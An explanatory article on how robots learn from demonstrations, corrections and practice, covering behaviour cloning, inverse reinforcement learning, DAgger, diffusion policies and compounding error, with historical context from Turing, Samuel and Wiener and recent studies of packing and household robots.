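# Can robots learn from their mistakes and from human example, and does this reduce programming failures?

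## What is robot learning, and what is a programming failure?

Robot learning is a branch of engineering in which robots acquire skills from data. The data can be recordings of a person doing the task, corrections a person makes while the robot works, or the robot's own attempts, each given a score. In the older method, which is still common, an engineer programs the skill movement by movement. Most of these robots are arms or humanoids, but a driverless car is also a robot, since it senses its surroundings and moves through them on its own.

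Robot learning may prevent programming errors because nobody writes out the learned behaviour by hand. How far it does so depends on how much hand-written software remains around the learned part, and on what counts as a programming failure.

### From camera to motor

Nearly every robot runs a loop many times a second. Sensors, such as cameras and devices that measure the angle of each joint, send readings to a computer. Software called the policy uses those readings to compute the next movement. A motor controller then supplies the electric current that produces the movement, and the sensors take new readings.

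In a learning robot, the policy is usually the part learned from data. People still write most of the surrounding software, including the motor controller, the code that reads and synchronizes the cameras, the limits on speed and force, and the rules for stopping. They also write the training program, which runs before the robot goes into service. The division varies between laboratories, and a policy can be partly learned and partly hand-written.

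A two-armed robot that packs a phone into a box will serve as an example here and in later sections. *ALOE* (2026), a study of how to improve robot policies after their first training, uses this task as a test. The robot has to pick the phone up from a table, fit it into a rigid container with almost no room to spare, and close the lid. Its policy receives three colour images (one from each wrist and one from the head), 32 numbers describing the state of the robot's body, and a written instruction to put the phone in the container and cover it. For each time step, the policy outputs 14 numbers, which set the joints and grippers of the two arms. It computes 50 steps ahead, and the robot carries out 25 of them before the policy computes again from new inputs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, has a longer version of the task in ten ordered steps, with a manual,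 a charging cable, and an adapter that one gripper must hand to the other in mid-air.

An engineer who programs this robot by hand measures where the box stands, writes code that finds the phone in the camera image, works out where the fingers should grip, and lists the arm movements in order. The engineer then adds branches for things that may go wrong, such as the phone lying face down or the lid jamming. The program has no branch for a situation the engineer did not think of.

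To teach the same job by demonstration, a person packs the phone by steering the two arms remotely while a computer records the images and movements. *ALOE* starts from 50 such recordings. A training program then adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the person did. This method is called behaviour cloning. When the robot still makes a mistake, a person can take over for a few seconds to correct it, and the recording of that correction also becomes training data.

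In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by practice. It packs phones by itself, over and over. People choose a rule that scores each attempt, and this score is called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely.

### Training, fine-tuning and the large models

The policy is normally a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. Training means giving the network an example, comparing its output with the desired output, adjusting the values slightly to shrink the gap, and repeating this many times. Nobody decides what any single value should be, and an engineer who inspects the finished network won't find a line like "grip the phone by its long edges".

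Fine-tuning continues the same process from a network already trained on broader material. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), from the engineering company Siemens, describes how this was done in a working factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot there must pick a transparent bag of accessories out of a cluttered pile, push it into the space left in a cardboard package, and make sure that nothing sticks up where the package closes. The engineers began with a ready-made policy, Pi0.5, and for this one task in one factory they recorded 2,535 episodes on site, about ten hours in total, or some 14 seconds per episode. They worked over repeated rounds, in which they gathered and sorted data, fine-tuned the policy, tested it, and recorded new data on how to recover from the failures they saw.

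Pi0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *NeSyPack* (2025) describes a common way to build such a model. A large network interprets the images and text, and a smaller network, the action expert, converts the result into commands for the robot. Other designs separate interpretation from movement further. In *$R^3$* (2026), a high-level model for a two-armed robot that packs groceries receives three camera images, the overall goal and its own previous instruction, and writes one short instruction for the robot to carry out. People write the text that frames this request, including the order of the images (base camera, left wrist, right wrist), so they can still make mistakes in this design.

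### Three sources of failure

Suppose someone connecting the cameras to the packing robot's software swaps the two wrist images. This is an error in code or settings. Either slot accepts any image, so the program does not crash or show a warning. The robot fumbles more than it should, and its engineers may blame the training data for weeks. Programmers call this a silent bug, an error that shows up only as worse behaviour. If the images were already swapped during training, the robot may work perfectly well, because its policy learned from the swapped images. It then breaks when a technician connects the cameras correctly. That would be a regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it.

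A wrongly stated goal is harder to spot, because every line of code can be correct. *ALOE* scores the phone task by subtracting one point for each step and deducting nothing more for finishing the job. A failure (a dropped phone, a bad insertion, damage, or running past 2,000 steps) subtracts a fixed penalty, whose size the engineers choose. In an invented example, a careful pack takes 900 steps, the penalty is 500, and a drop ends the attempt. If one simply adds up the points, the careful pack scores about −900, while a robot that drops the phone at step 100 scores about −600. A reinforcement learning algorithm that is working correctly would then push the robot towards dropping phones. A penalty of 2,000 or more prevents this, because no success within the step limit can then score below a failure.

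The remaining source is the learned fault, which is wrong behaviour that came out of training even though the code ran as written and the goal was right. The starting positions in *ALOE* vary within a range of 3 cm in each direction. If all fifty demonstrations kept to that range and a phone then arrived 10 cm off on the packing line, the robot might reach for where phones used to lie, close its gripper on air, and shut the lid of an empty box. The evaluation rules in *Learning from Fleet Experience* end a trial at the third empty grasp in a row. A rule like that would record the fault but not teach the robot where to reach.

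Here, a programming error is a mistake that people made in the code, the settings or the stated goal, and a programming failure is wrong or harmful behaviour in operation that such an error causes. A learned fault therefore does not count as a programming failure, so a robot that learns could have far fewer programming failures than its hand-programmed predecessor and still drop as many phones. People who disagree about whether learning removes bugs or only moves them elsewhere may be counting different things in the same robot.

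The border between programming errors and learned faults is not sharp. Somebody chose to record fifty demonstrations and to keep the phone near one spot, and one could call that choice a mistake. As a rough test, a fault is a programming error if engineers would fix it by editing a line of code, a setting or the scoring rule, and probably a learned fault if they would have to collect more data.

### Turing, Samuel and Wiener

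The hope that learning machines will need less programming is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking and guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. (At that rate, sixty people working seven days a week would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years.) He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a simple program comparable to a child's mind and then educating it.

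Part of that education would be reward and punishment, which Turing defined without reference to feelings. A punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes them more likely to. This is close to how reinforcement learning works now. Turing also saw that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information each time, so the pupil needs another channel, such as orders in a language. He accepted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine, and that learned processes would never make the result completely certain.

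In the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, Arthur Samuel described a working program that played checkers by looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It learned by storing positions with their scores and by adjusting the weights. After eight or ten hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it. Samuel complained that programmers had to specify every method "in minute and exact detail", and he expected learning from experience to eventually remove much of that work.

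But Samuel's own account shows how much the programmer still had to specify. He wrote the rules of the game and supplied the list of features that the program could weigh. He also fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage, because if it were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Samuel described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. Reversing it would be the same kind of error as the packing robot's wrongly stated goal, which came more than sixty years later. Another problem arose when the program had two kings against one. Every available move still led to an eventual win, so the program had no basis for choosing the most direct route and could delay the win indefinitely. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a position's score for each move needed to reach it. The one-point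 penalty per step in the phone task serves the same purpose.

The following spring, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, cited checkers machines like Samuel's in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine that comes to beat its programmer has escaped his complete control, and that people may understand what such a machine is doing only after it has done it. His examples are about goals. A machine that learns war from war games will pursue the games' rules for victory, and if those differ from what the country wants, it may win on points even if the country does not survive. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell. Where people cannot step in quickly, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of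 it".

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a passage reproduced with omissions in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

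Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than it seems, since the bottle factory owner is in trouble because he gets exactly what he put in. Samuel's reply fits errors in code and goals fairly well, because people made those errors and can look for them. It is a poor fit for the learned fault, because nobody put the reach for empty air into the packing robot, unless choosing the fifty demonstrations counts as putting it in. Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher supports Wiener on whether anyone would notice in time.

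In drafts of a commentary on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and objected to blaming the computer "for man's failings". More relevant to robots, he observed that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underrated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world, and in particular how much even the most menial factory job depends on sight. A phone on a table comes with neither the 32 playing squares of a checkers board nor rules that anyone can write down.

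### Programming by demonstration

Another line of work concerned who should do the programming. In *SmallStar*, Halbert describes a system he built between 1980 and 1984 on a simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons on a desktop. He wanted to let users program the systems they used by carrying out a task once while the computer recorded it.

Billard, Calinon and colleagues, in *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2008), date robotics' own version to about thirty years earlier. In early systems, a worker moved the robot's arm through a series of positions, by hand or by remote control, and the robot played them back. This needs no programming language, and it suits a production line where every part is identical and arrives in the same place. Our packing robot could work this way if the phone never shifted by more than the clearance in the box. If it shifts further,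 playback fails and the robot has to generalise, which means working out from examples what to do in a position nobody showed it.

Learned faults arise when a robot generalises, because replaying a recording involves no guesses that could be wrong. But demonstrations also make learning easier. Billard and colleagues' main reason for using them is that they reduce the range of possibilities a learner has to search. For example, fifty recordings of a phone being packed rule out nearly all the ways two arms can move over a table.

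Researchers now mostly use the terms imitation learning or learning from demonstration. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) defines this as acquiring new skills by learning to imitate an expert, and predicts that it will reduce manual programming until factories no longer need robotics specialists. In 1959, Samuel more modestly hoped to eliminate "much" of the detailed programming. The engineers in Erlangen, who used ten hours of recordings and repeated rounds of testing and repair, still needed specialists.

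## How does a robot learn from human example?

Most robots that learn from people use behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older idea, the robot tries to work out what the person wanted and finds its own movements to achieve it.

### Behaviour cloning, step by step

First, someone has to steer the robot. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from Toyota Research Institute, describes a typical setup with two arms on a table. The operator's hand movements set the desired gripper positions, which hand-written software converts into joint angles while keeping the arms from colliding. Other software makes the joints yield a little on contact, like springs. The learned policy sends its own commands through the same software, so an error in that software can spoil both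 the demonstrations and the robot's later work.

Meanwhile a computer stores pairs of observations and actions. In the Toyota set-up, an observation contains up to six camera images, the position of each gripper, how far each is open, and a written instruction. The action is where the grippers should go next. If our packing robot takes 30 seconds to pack a phone and the computer records ten pairs a second, one demonstration gives 300 pairs and fifty give 15,000.

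Training needs a measure of the mismatch between the policy's outputs and the recorded actions, called the loss. The simplest is the average squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

Here $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $a_i$ is what the person did, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable values $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The formula has no term for the phone, the box or success, so a recording in which the operator drops the phone counts as much as a perfect one.

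A more general version lets the policy assign a probability to every possible movement, and training raises the probability of the recorded ones. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, the paper that introduced the model Siemens later fine-tuned in Erlangen, give this as the usual objective for vision-language-action models:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\ \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

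$D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short run of actions starting at time $t$, which researchers call an action chunk. Squared error is the special case in which the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around one movement.

Toyota's policy predicts 16 steps at a time, at ten steps a second, and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy predicts again. Predicting several steps together makes the movement smoother and gives the robot fewer chances to switch to a different movement halfway through a grasp. But the robot then acts on old information for 0.8 seconds. If the phone slips just after the cameras take their images, the arm continues its planned movement until the next prediction.

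### Why the average of two good demonstrations can be bad

People do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and the box. In half of the demonstrations the operator passes 10 cm to the left of the cup's centre, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. Call these actions −10 and +10. If the policy outputs a single number $x$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+10)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(x-10)^2 = x^2+100.$$

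This is smallest at $x=0$, which sends the gripper straight into the cup. The error there is 100, compared with 200 for either safe route. Even if 70% of the demonstrations go left, the output with the smallest error is 4 cm left of centre, where the gripper still hits a cup 9 cm wide.

By the rough test from the previous section, the failure in this example is a programming error, even though nothing malfunctions and every demonstration was good. It counts as one because the fix is to replace the loss function, and more data of the same kind would change nothing.

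Diffusion policies are one cure. During training, the program takes a recorded action chunk, adds a known amount of random noise, and trains the network to identify the noise. The Toyota team's loss is

$$L(\theta)=\left\lVert \epsilon_k-\epsilon_\theta(O_t,\ A_t+\epsilon_k,\ k)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $A_t$ is the recorded chunk, $O_t$ the observation, $\epsilon_k$ the added noise and $k$ the noise level. In operation the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable movement remains.

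This loss is also a squared error, but the robot avoids the cup because the network weights each route by how likely it is to have produced the noisy value. Say the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the noisy value is −6. That value could have come from −10 with a little noise or from +10 with a lot, and the first is more than a hundred times as likely. The average weighted by those odds is about −9.8, well to the left. At very high noise levels, the two routes are nearly indistinguishable and the average is close to the middle, but as the noise falls, the random starting point tips the result to one side. Over many attempts, the robot goes left about half the time and right the other half.

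Flow matching, which Black and colleagues use, works in much the same way. It mixes a recorded action $a$ with noise $\omega$ to get $\tau a+(1-\tau)\omega$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the action. Their robot follows that direction in ten small steps to produce each chunk.

### Inferring what the person wanted

A robot trained by behavioral cloning copies a person's route around a cup without learning the reason for it. If someone takes the cup away, the robot may well keep making the detour.

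Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrated behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour would have been the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward. The robot can then pursue the inferred reward in places where nobody gave a demonstration. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng developed one such method in 2004 and, with Adam Coates, applied the approach to helicopter aerobatics such as flips and rolls. The approach also suits driving, because a good driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes, but few drivers could write down how much weight they give to each.

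However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a person carries the phone around a glass of water, which takes 6 seconds, rather than directly over it, which takes 4. If the penalty is one point per second plus $c$ points for passing over the glass, the detour has a penalty of 6 and the direct way $4+c$, so the person's choice makes sense for any $c$ above 2. Both $c=3$ and $c=3{,}000$ therefore fit every recording perfectly. But if someone moves the table so that the detour takes 20 seconds, a robot using $c=3$ carries the phone over the water, for a penalty of 7, while a robot using $c=3{,}000$ still goes around.

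Recording the original scene a thousand more times would not show which of the two rewards is right. An even worse candidate, a reward of zero for everything, fits any demonstration because it makes all behaviour equally good. Engineers therefore add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring the one that makes the person's choice win by the widest margin. They usually also choose what the reward can depend on. If the person was keeping clear of a charging cable, a reward that depends only on seconds and glasses cannot represent that.

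When a robot infers its goal from demonstrations, engineers no longer have to set the penalty for a dropped phone by hand, which removes one way to program the wrong goal. But the inferred goal may seem right in every recorded scene and still be wrong when the table moves. Demonstrating the task in varied scenes and asking the person both narrow the range of possible goals, but neither guarantees that only one is left.

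### What large collections of demonstrations achieve

The large models of the last few years mostly learn by cloning, or copying, human demonstrations. The Toyota team wanted to know whether a policy trained on hundreds of tasks and then fine-tuned on one does better than a policy trained on that one task from scratch. They call the broadly trained kind a large behaviour model. Theirs learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The institute's own data made up 545 of those hours and covered 532 tasks, and the rest came from other groups' collections.

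The testing is the most valuable part of the study. The team ran 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the policies were tested in random order, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. A transparent image on a screen helped them put every object back where it had been for the previous policy.

Earlier training helped most when there were few demonstrations of the task. With 49 demonstrations of putting a kiwi in the middle of a table, the policy trained from scratch succeeded in 44% of its real-world attempts and the fine-tuned large model in 82%. With 490 demonstrations of turning a mug the right way up, the figures were 84% and 88%. On a much longer task, setting a breakfast tray, the from-scratch policy never finished, and the large model did better with 15% of the 229 demonstrations (about 34). Overall, the team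 estimates that fine-tuning a large model needs three to five times less task-specific data to reach the same performance.

The large model without fine-tuning was no better overall than the single-task policies, and it often did a different task from the one it was given. The five long real-world tasks included slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. The large model's advantage in full successes was statistically clear on only two of these tasks, although it got measurably further through four.

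A coding error also affected the study. Before training, software rescales the recorded movements to a common range, using figures calculated separately for each source of data. The software rescaled some recordings with another source's figures, and the team noticed only after finishing the evaluations. In a smaller rerun in simulation, the error made little difference under familiar conditions, but the corrected model did better on 4 of 16 tasks when lighting, textures and camera positions changed. The original model beat its competitors despite learning from partly garbled data, which is probably why nobody caught the mistake sooner. Barreiros and colleagues have since published the study in *Science Robotics*.

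Black and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, tested whether a robot can work in a home it has never seen. They trained a model on about 400 hours of demonstrations by wheeled two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web. In some later examples, an expert guided the robot only by giving verbal instructions, such as "pick up the plate", one step at a time. Leaving these examples out made the model significantly worse.

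The robots then put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers in three real homes that were not in the training data. Each task had ten trials, with partial credit for partial completion, and many took two to five minutes. The paper reports consistent success. Tests in mock homes also compared models trained on data from 3 to 104 locations. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the model trained on 104 performed roughly as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes themselves.

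So nobody had to write code for those particular kitchens, or even record demonstrations in them, which is a real saving in programming. The remaining mistakes look like faults in learning. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill when their own arm blocked the view, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. But ten trials per task is weak evidence, and it comes from the company that built the model. The Toyota team, whose own standard was fifty trials, warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few.

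### Learning from videos of people

A modern dataset of steered demonstrations takes thousands of hours of skilled operators' time on dedicated robots, according to *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But video of people doing chores already exists in enormous quantities, and some recent models train on it before training on any robot data.

But a video contains no motor commands, so there is no $a_i$ to put in the loss. One solution is to have a network compress the change between two frames into a short code, a "latent action", and train the policy to predict the codes. Another is to train the policy to predict what the camera will see next. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, compared both with ordinary action prediction, using the same number of training samples for each. They used robot recordings, which include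 the true actions for comparison.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, a policy trained only on actions succeeded 96.5% of the time. Devoting half of the training samples to predicting future images raised this to as much as 98.2%, but none of the three kinds of latent action beat the action-only policy. On CALVIN, where the robot must complete five tasks in a row, the best kind of latent action raised the share of runs that completed all five from 70.3% to 77.0%, and the worst lowered it to 42.1%. Image prediction, the more successful method, still used the robot's recorded actions as an input during training, so it can't be applied directly to film of people. Still, the results suggest that a demonstration contains usable information beyond the movements themselves.

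Human video made for robots also takes time to collect. Kim and colleagues note that EgoVerse, a collection of 50,000 first-person clips, took about 1,500 hours of recording in person. They tried to get more from existing recordings by having a model write fuller descriptions of each clip. A system that chose a suitable description for each task raised success in a simulated kitchen by five percentage points. They also compared a policy built on a video model with a vision-language-action model. Before any descriptions were added, the video-based policy averaged 16% success on a second set of simulated tasks, and the vision-language-action model averaged 44%. The two differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle how useful video is, but it gives no sign that video can already replace steering a robot.

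Demonstrating a task with a handheld device is a compromise between operating a robot and filming a person. No robot has to be present, but the recording still shows a tool's movements, whereas ordinary video shows only fingers. The Toyota data include 32 hours of these demonstrations, recorded in everyday surroundings and covering 129 tasks.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars going into their training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

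The objection to teaching robots from video is that video doesn't record touch or force. Film of someone closing the lid on a phone box looks nearly the same whether the finger presses lightly or five times as hard. When the person feels the lid catch, eases off, shifts the phone a little and tries again, the camera records only a short pause.

Robots without a sense of touch can already do some work that depends on contact. Toyota's control policy receives images and gripper positions but no touch readings, yet it has sometimes fitted a brake rotor and tightened its lockring with a tool. Demonstrations in which a person steers the robot can also convey force indirectly. Because the arms yield like springs, an operator who wants to press harder commands a position slightly below the surface, and a policy that copies those commands reproduces some of the pressure.

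This reply has two limits. The rotor task took 533 demonstrations on one robot station, with simple two-part grippers and no fingers to coordinate. The reply also applies only to steering. Film of a person contains no requested positions, so Brooks's objection still looks strong against the plan to learn dexterity mainly by watching people. Touch sensors on the robot would not answer the objection by themselves, because the film would still contain no touch data to compare with their readings.

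### What else the robot copies

A cloned policy reproduces whatever was in the recordings. Some Toyota demonstrations begin with the robot standing still because the operator was slow to start or the steering program's screen loaded after the recorder. These pauses made up 11.7% of the institute's simulated data and 3.3% of its real data.

In simulation, the policies learned to stand still. On a task that required turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned large model never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. It succeeded 33.5% of the time, against 68.5% for the policy trained from scratch. The team had already cut the idle moments from the fine-tuning data, so the habit must have come from the earlier, broader training and persisted through fine-tuning. They saw no such delays on the real robots, probably because the real recordings contained much less idling. In simulation,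 a slow-loading screen, which is an ordinary software problem, led to robot behaviour that no one would find by reading the policy's code.

Cutting the idle moments from the early data as well made the robots start promptly, but before fine-tuning, the large model did the wrong task more often. The team guesses that the idle frames had been useful by accident. These frames show the scene before anything has moved, when several tasks look identical and only the instruction distinguishes them, so training on them may have forced the network to use the instruction.

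Bad habits can be harder to spot than idling. If three operators in ten let the phone scrape the edge of the box, a diffusion policy that imitates them accurately will scrape it in about three attempts out of ten. Cloning copies the demonstrations without measuring which were better, so to outperform its teachers, the robot has to practice the task with a reward for doing it well.

One way to deal with poor recordings is to remove them, and the evidence so far favours doing this late in training. Black and colleagues first trained on a much broader mixture of data, then kept only robot episodes that succeeded and stayed below a set length for the final stage. The Toyota team likewise found that adding other groups' varied data, some of it without instructions, to the early training helped, particularly when they had few demonstrations of the final task.

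A collection of demonstrations can also be too clean, because people who demonstrate well rarely get into trouble and so seldom show how to get out of it. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving in the late 1980s, had this problem. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the network got no examples of returning from the edge. On this view, a policy trained on flawless data is fragile, because one small mistake takes the robot into situations where it has no example to copy, and there it makes more mistakes (compounding error). The engineers in Erlangen seem to have reached a similar conclusion when they went back to record recoveries from the failures they had seen.

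Keeping only short, successful episodes can make the problem worse. If an operator fumbles the phone, picks it up again and finishes the job, the episode is successful but slow, so a length limit is likely to exclude it. Keeping the whole recording isn't ideal either, because the policy would learn the fumble as well as the recovery. Operators can instead leave the phone jammed half out of the box before they start recording, then demonstrate only the repair.

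## Why do copied skills break down, and how do human corrections help?

Copied skills often break down through compounding error, a danger Pomerleau (1989) saw in *ALVINN*. The first version of his driving system learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads and then followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that the examples would have to include recoveries from mistakes.

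Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour while the network learned to match the steering to a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover, so a program shifted every image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back from each position. This added 14 off-centre examples for every real image. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

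Shifting the images works because a programmer can calculate how the road would look from half a metre further left and which way to steer from there. Nobody has a formula like that for a phone jammed half out of its box. The shifting program is also written by hand, so a sign error in its code would have trained the van to steer off the road.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage a small error rate can do. Suppose an attempt lasts $T$ steps and a single step can cost at most 1. In the situations an expert gets into, the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the average of these probabilities over the attempt. Until its first slip, the robot is exactly where the expert would have been, so the chance that the first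 slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case the robot never finds its way back, and the slip and all the steps after it, $T-t+1$ in total, cost 1 each. Adding up over all the steps at which the first slip could happen gives

$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\ =\ T^2\epsilon .$$

Suppose our packing robot makes ten decisions a second for 50 seconds, so $T=500$, and one decision in 5,000 is wrong, so $\epsilon=0.0002$. At a constant error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.9998^{500}$, or about 9.5%. If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the robot would lose an average of a tenth of a step per attempt. Under the bound, however, the average loss can be as high as $0.0002\times500^2=50$ steps. It reaches 50 if all the risk falls on the first step, giving the robot a 10% chance of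 losing all 500 steps. If the risk is spread evenly, the average loss is at most about 25 steps. Doubling the task's length quadruples the bound.

On recordings held back from training, this policy would match the expert's actions 99.98% of the time. This is why a cloned policy can score very well on recorded data and still fail when the robot attempts the task.

The bound is an upper limit, and a robot that drifts off course and happens to drift back does much better. But the bound can't be lowered in general without further assumptions, because in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

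### Training on the robot's own situations

The same paper introduces a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like ordinary cloning, by training a policy on demonstrations. The policy then controls the robot while a computer records every situation it gets into, including the bad ones, and the expert labels each with the action they would have taken. If the phone is jammed against the edge of the box, for example, the expert might choose a small backward movement. The program adds these new situation-action pairs to all the old ones, trains the next policy on the whole collection, and puts that policy in control for another round. At the end, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation.

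In the early rounds, the expert can also control the robot part of the time. Otherwise, the barely trained policy would make so many mistakes that it would fill the collected data with situations a better policy never reaches.

To see why this lowers the cost, suppose the robot acts for the first few steps of an attempt and the expert does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the robot's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the first step to the last takes $T$ such moves, so the robot acting alone costs at most $uT\epsilon$ more than the expert.

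If an expert can correct any mistake in five extra steps, then $u=5$ and the packing robot loses at most $5\times500\times0.0002=0.5$ steps, compared with 50 before. Doubling the length of the task now only doubles the bound. But if one wrong action can crack the phone, no expert can repair the damage, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the advantage disappears.

The symbol $\epsilon$ now stands for the error rate in the robot's own situations. Keeping it at 0.0002 is harder, since the policy has to be right in more kinds of situation. The number of rounds the guarantee requires also grows roughly with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race with a human expert and *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert. It did better than earlier methods on both. A kart that leaves the track can usually drive back onto it, so $u$ was probably small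 in that game.

### Does length always make copying worse?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how that rate depends on the demonstrations when training raises the log-probability of the recorded actions. A longer demonstration contains more actions, and all of them help if the same network handles every step. With this training and a consistent expert, the chance that the robot departs from the expert at least once during an attempt depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy, and does not grow with the number of steps.

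The extra penalty therefore grows only in proportion to $T$ when every step can be penalized. When the whole attempt gets a single score, such as packed or not packed, its length has no effect. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Under their assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage over plain cloning.

The assumptions are demanding, because the policy must be able to represent the expert exactly and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert varies at random, quadratic growth can return. Human operators move past a cup on the left one day and on the right the next, and they react to things the cameras miss. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction with an expert to help in practice, but think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

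Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that Foster's result does not carry over to most robots. The result relies on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action nearly all the time. That is possible when the actions are a few buttons on a game controller, but a gripper's position is continuous, so the policy is always slightly off.

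They prove that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even on a machine that settles down by itself after a disturbance. For example, if an error of 0.1 mm grows by 10% per step, it reaches about 12 mm after 50 steps and nearly 1.4 metres after 100. The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The steering that keeps one machine steady makes the other unstable, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which machine the robot has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not match the demonstrations. In a simulation of this hard case, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

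The proof applies to policies that are smooth and respond to each situation in one fixed way, however engineers train them. It does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks. In the simulation, a diffusion policy strayed less than ordinary cloning did, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time helped further. Roboticists usually justify diffusion policies by the need to copy people who do a task in several ways, so the reduced straying is a separate reason to use them. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. Pomerleau spread his by shifting the images. On a machine that does not settle down by itself, however, no method can manage with recordings alone in the worst case.

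The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its performance did not fall with length, so exponential growth can happen but doesn't always. Neither result predicts how a particular robot will behave in a particular factory.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *RaC* that even the best specialised policies hang a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time after more than 5,000 demonstrations. They attribute these failures to the demonstrations, which mostly show clean successes.

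### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail because it has learned to react to the wrong thing. Suppose a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign that the driver is braking, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. If it does, it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to use the pedestrian instead, and it drives well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain causal misidentification, now usually known as causal confusion.

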